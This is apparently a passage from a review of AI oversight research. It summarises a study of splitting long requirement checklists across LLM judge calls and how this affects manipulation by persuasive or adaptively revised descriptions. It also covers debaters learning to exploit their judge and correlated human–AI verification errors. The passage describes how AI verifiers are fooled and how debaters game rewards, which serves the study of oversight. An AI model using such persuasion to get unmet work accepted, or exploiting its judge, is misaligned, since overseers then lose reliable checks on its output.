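Debate is meant to help with claims that are hard to judge, but an AI verifier can also fail because it has too many easy claims to judge. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) studied LLM judges that decided whether a piece of work met each requirement on a long list. They compared checking the whole list in one model call with splitting it across several calls. Every call received the full work.

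The table shows agreement with expert grades, measured by Cohen's kappa. In the middle column, the single call uses as much computation as all the divided calls combined.

| Work being judged | LLM judge | One call | One call, larger budget | Divided calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research replication, 116 requirements | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal documents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
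| Clinical trials, 22 questions each | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

More computation alone did little. Akinwande and colleagues explain this with a simple model of the chance that a judge catches an unmet requirement:

P(catch) = ρ × g(b/n) × h(n)

Here ρ is the chance that the evidence could reveal the problem, b is the call's budget and n is the number of requirements it covers. g rises with the budget per requirement, and h falls once a call has too many requirements to handle. Suppose a judge has 100 requirements and a total budget of 1,000 units. A single call covering everything has 10 units per requirement. If the judge instead makes ten calls, each with 100 units and ten requirements, there are still 10 units per requirement. g is the same in both cases, but h is higher for the smaller calls.

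Dividing the list of requirements helps only when it is too long for the judge. It brought no clear gain for stronger judges on the 22 clinical questions, or on code patches that a model could check by reading them one at a time. Dividing as finely as possible isn't best either. In one comparison, groups of 32 requirements gave a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one requirement per call, and used far less computation.

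An overloaded judge is also easier to manipulate. Akinwande and colleagues generated several favourable descriptions of the same work and selected the one that got the most requirements accepted. On the replication where dividing the judge's calls helped most, choosing from eight descriptions raised the share of unmet requirements that the judge accepted from 8% to 30%. With divided calls, the share was 4%. Across four replications, dividing the calls brought an average improvement of 9 percentage points.

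Division did not stop judges from being persuaded about individual requirements. A judge that looks carefully at one point can still believe a one-sided argument about it. In the legal test, persuasive text raised acceptance of unmet requirements from 33% to 51%, and division lowered it only to 40%. Adding a model that argued the opposite case reduced acceptance to 16%.

The protection was weaker when the attacker could revise the text in response to the judge's decisions. Over five rounds, the attacker got 55% of the unmet requirements accepted at least once when the judge split its judging across several calls, and 52% when the judge used a single call. With an opposing advocate, the figure was 39%, but the judge then wrongly rejected 24% to 31% of the requirements that the work met.

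Lawyers and other experts supplied the grades used as the correct answers, but only LLM judges were tested on the manipulated descriptions. We don't know whether the same text would have persuaded a human reviewer, or whether dividing a long list among several people would protect them.

### How the remedies affect joint failure

| Remedy | Effect on people's errors | Effect on AI verifiers' errors | Result against an adversary that adapts |
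|---|---|---|---|
| Prover–verifier training | Fewer than after training for correctness alone | Harder to fool with deliberately wrong solutions | The verifier improved over several rounds |
| Debate or a critic | Fewer in three studies | Fewer for some models, more for others | Mixed |
| Dividing a checklist | Not tested | Fewer when the list is too long | Little protection from persuasion |
| Division with an opposing advocate | Not tested | Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections | Partial protection |

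Carro and colleagues review training experiments that give mixed results for debate. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker LLM judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training with AI feedback.

Almost all the measured benefits are reductions in each check's own error rate. Accuracy figures don't show what happens to φ, and some of these remedies could raise it. After a debate, the person and the AI verifier have read the same arguments, so both lack any point that the honest debater missed. Shi and colleagues saw φ rise when people had a model's help, because people copied its errors. Dividing a checklist may also raise φ if it mainly removes mistakes that people would not have made. Even when φ rises, joint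 failures can become less common if the error rates fall far enough, as the debate figures show.

Mixing different models comes closest to targeting the correlation itself. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven LLM judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel contained different models. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In those uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In mixed panels, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% against 11.1%). The mixed panels also had different personas, so mixing models may not explain the whole gain, and accuracy is only indirect evidence about φ.

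The adversaries in these experiments adapted only to AI verifiers. The sneaky prover learned from a small model's scores, and the attacker in the legal test learned from an LLM judge's decisions. People saw some of the sneaky prover's solutions, but their verdicts did not influence its training. None of these experiments included an adversary that learned from both checks, which could look for errors that get past a debate, a divided checklist and a human reader.
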